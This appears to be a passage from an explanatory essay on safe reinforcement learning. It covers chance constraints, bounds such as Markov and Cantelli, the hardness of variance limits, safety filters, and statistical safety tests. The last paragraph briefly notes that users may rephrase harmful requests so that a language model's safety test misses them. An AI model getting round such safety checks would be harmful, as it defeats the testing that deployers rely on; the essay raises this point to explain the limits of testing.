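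Suppose the van's trip has 20 legs, and each leg burns 0.2 or 0.6 litres with equal probability, independently of the others. The van burns 8 litres on average and exceeds its ten-litre budget on 0.6% of trips. The table shows how this plan does on five tests for a 5% limit:

| Test | Result | Pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact probability | 0.6% | Yes |
| Average of the worst 5% of trips | 9.8 litres | Yes |
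| Hoeffding's inequality | At most 8.2% | No |
| Cantelli's inequality | At most 16.7% | No |
| Markov's inequality | At most 80% | No |

Markov's inequality uses only the average and the budget, so its bound here is 8/10, more than 130 times the true probability. Its advantage is that the planner only has to solve a linear program.

Cantelli's inequality also uses the variance $\sigma^2$. If the average is $\mu$, it bounds the probability of exceeding $B$ by

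$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + (B-\mu)^2}.$$

Khonji describes earlier planners that use Hoeffding's inequality to get a tighter bound than Markov's. The inequality uses the range of each leg's fuel consumption and requires the legs to be independent. They are no longer independent if the van chooses its roads according to how much fuel it has left.

Conditional value-at-risk, the average over the worst 5% of trips, is the most accurate substitute in this example. It is harder to optimise because the best policy for a total cost may need exponential memory.

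Geng and Xie describe a special case in which the chance constraint on a one-off decision needs no substitute. If the uncertain quantities follow a normal distribution and enter the constraint linearly, limiting the chance of exceeding the budget to 5% is equivalent to keeping the average cost plus 1.645 standard deviations within the budget, and the resulting problem is easy to solve. When the agent makes a series of decisions, however, the standard deviation of the total cost is hard to control.

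Even an exact chance constraint can encourage unsafe behaviour. In *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026), controllers broke the safety constraint on some runs because doing so lowered the cost. In the simplest test, unsafe runs had an average cost of 0.96 and safe runs 16.38. The overall average of 9.84 implies that about 42% of runs were unsafe. The paper proposes minimising only the cost of safe runs, which removes this incentive. With that change, the average cost of unsafe runs rose to 6.85, while that of safe runs stayed almost the same, at 16.23.

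### Limits on variance

Cantelli's inequality is a reason to limit the average and the variance together, but *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2011) proves that maximising the average reward under a limit on the reward's variance is NP-hard. Even deciding whether any policy has zero variance is hard.

In the proof, the process ends immediately with probability 1/2, and the total reward is 0. Otherwise the agent adds or subtracts each whole number in a list. The variance is zero only if the total is always 0, which requires splitting the list into two groups with equal sums. For the numbers 3, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 1 from the mountain crossings, the agent can add the 3 and one of the 2s and subtract the rest.

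Allowing a small variance doesn't make this problem easier. If the numbers have an even sum but no equal split exists, the total is at least 2 or at most −2 whenever the process continues. The variance is then at least 1, so any limit below 1 is as hard to meet as a limit of zero.

If the policy can depend on the reward earned so far, Mannor and Tsitsiklis can solve the problem in pseudo-polynomial time. They add the running total $W$ to the state and use

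$$\operatorname{Var}(W) = \mathbb{E}[W^2] - (\mathbb{E}[W])^2.$$

Both averages on the right are linear in the occupancy measure of the enlarged problem. If the policy can depend only on the state and the step, the problem is NP-hard even when every reward is −1, 0 or 1, so no algorithm can solve every such problem exactly in polynomial time unless P = NP. *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that there was no efficient method for total rewards over a fixed horizon, as in investment planning, and proposes a new algorithm.

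A variance limit can also make an agent turn down rewards. In an example from Mannor and Tsitsiklis, the agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and can then take a guaranteed reward of 1. To keep the variance of its total reward at zero, it must take the second reward after a 0 and refuse it after a 1, so that the total is always 1.

### Removing unsafe actions in advance

Some methods train an ordinary policy and add a filter that blocks or corrects dangerous actions. Gan and Mandal note that constraints required to hold at every step with probability one often amount to a list of safe actions for each state and time. Such a filter works well when the danger depends only on where the agent is, such as near a cliff.

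With one fuel budget, a filter can block any action after which the van might run out of fuel even if it then drove as economically as possible. Backward induction computes how much fuel the van would need, so the filter blocks only unsafe actions.

With two budgets, deciding whether a safe continuation exists is NP-hard. A simpler filter could block only actions that would immediately exceed a budget, but the van might then get stuck. Suppose the six mountain crossings come in the order 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, and the van has 5 litres and 5 euros. After five crossings, it may have used 4 litres and 3 euros without exceeding either budget. The last crossing needs 3 more litres or 3 more euros, and either would exceed its budget. Giving each crossing an equal share of both budgets also fails, because 5/6 of a litre and 5/6 of a euro are not enough for any of them.

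### The cost of data and the cost of computation

Learning a problem's details can be much easier than solving it. If the van has to make sixty mountain crossings, trying each one by both routes reveals every cost in 120 observations, but there are still about $10^{18}$ combinations of routes to choose from.

Lu and Yi calculate how much data an agent needs under a discounted chance constraint. They assume that the agent can sample the outcome of any action in any state and that each action has only a few possible outcomes. Apart from constants and logarithms, the number of samples needed is

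$$\frac{SA}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2} + \frac{1}{\rho^2}\right),$$

where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions. The first term in the brackets is for the data needed to earn within $\varepsilon$ of a comparison policy, and the second is for the data needed to check the constraint. The comparison policy is the best one that stays below the allowed probability of overspending by a margin $\rho$, when the planner rounds costs up. Lu and Yi also prove that no method can need fewer samples in general, except for constants and logarithms.

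If rewards are at most 1 per step, the total discounted reward is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$. The two terms are equal when $\rho = (1-\gamma)\varepsilon$. For example, if the agent may lose 0.5% of the maximum reward and the safety margin is 0.5 percentage points, the formula is only twice as large as it would be without the chance constraint.

The result doesn't conflict with NP-hardness, because it assumes a planner that can find a near-optimal policy after the data are collected. In both experiments that test this method, the planner checks every candidate policy. The battery experiment uses a model of an electricity network with 14 connection points. The model has 176 states and 5 actions, but Lu and Yi consider only 145 policies. One leaves the battery idle, and the others charge or discharge it when demand and the battery's charge cross set levels.

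They compare their method with one based on Markov's inequality. The chance constraint lets the total overload exceed 0.30 with probability at most 15%, so the Markov version requires the average total overload to be at most 0.045. Their own method usually needed only 1,500 samples for each state-action pair. The Markov version returned no policy with 10,000 samples per pair but always returned one with 20,000. Even with perfect knowledge of the probabilities, the Markov version's best policy would earn about 0.2% less than the best policy under the chance constraint.

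The loss was larger in an artificial problem with 256 policies. The chance constraint allowed the discounted cost to exceed 0.5 with probability at most 13%, and the agent incurred a cost only when it entered one bad state. Entering that state early enough to exceed 0.5 added a cost of between 0.51 and 1, so limiting the average cost to 0.065 allowed far fewer visits than the chance constraint did. With eight million samples for each combination of state and action, the Markov version earned 3.91, while Lu and Yi's method earned 4.40, which was about the best possible.

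Another method from Lu and Yi, which needs no such planner, adjusts a randomised policy in small steps, then tests the result on new simulated runs. In the artificial problem, it used 168 million runs for training and about 600,000 for the test. The policy that passed broke the limit on 12.6% of runs and earned 4.30, about 5% less than the best randomised policy found by numerical search. The method may stop at a policy that is only locally good, or return "UNRESOLVED" if the policy fails the test.

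### Worst cases and safety guarantees

The hardness results concern only the worst case, which is a convincing objection to them for problems with only a few constraints. The hard instances with one chance constraint or two hard budgets need numbers with many digits, but nobody knows a van's fuel consumption to thirty digits, and errors in the model would matter far more than differences that small. If the planner can measure costs in ordinary units, a table of running totals is often small enough to use.

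The hardness results rule out a fast method that never returns an infeasible policy and always finds a feasible one when it exists. They do not rule out safety guarantees, because a fast method can avoid returning an infeasible policy on every instance if it sometimes returns nothing. A safety guarantee must hold in the worst case, so a method that works on typical problems gives little assurance to someone who doesn't know whether their problem is typical. This is a good reason not to trust an unchecked policy.

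HC-RLHF and Lu and Yi's algorithms do this, up to a small chance of statistical error. Training can use any heuristic as long as a reliable test follows it. It is then useful to measure how often the method returns a policy and how much reward that policy earns, because a method that always reports failure never returns an unsafe policy but is useless.

Reporting failure is acceptable only if the system has a safe default. A company can keep its old language model, and a van can stay in the depot. An aircraft in flight cannot simply stop, so its planner must ensure in advance that a safe option will always remain. With two conflicting budgets, ensuring this is the same hard problem as finding a policy that meets both.

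The objection is also weaker when there are many constraints. The problem is hard when each town has its own limit, even though every cost is a small whole number and the limits allow some slack, so more realistic measurements would not make it easier.

A test also covers only the conditions it was run under. Chittepu and colleagues assume that users will send the same kinds of prompts after deployment as in the test, and warn that people may rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection. The prompts that matter most for safety may then be rare in the test data, and a larger sample drawn the same way would not fix this.
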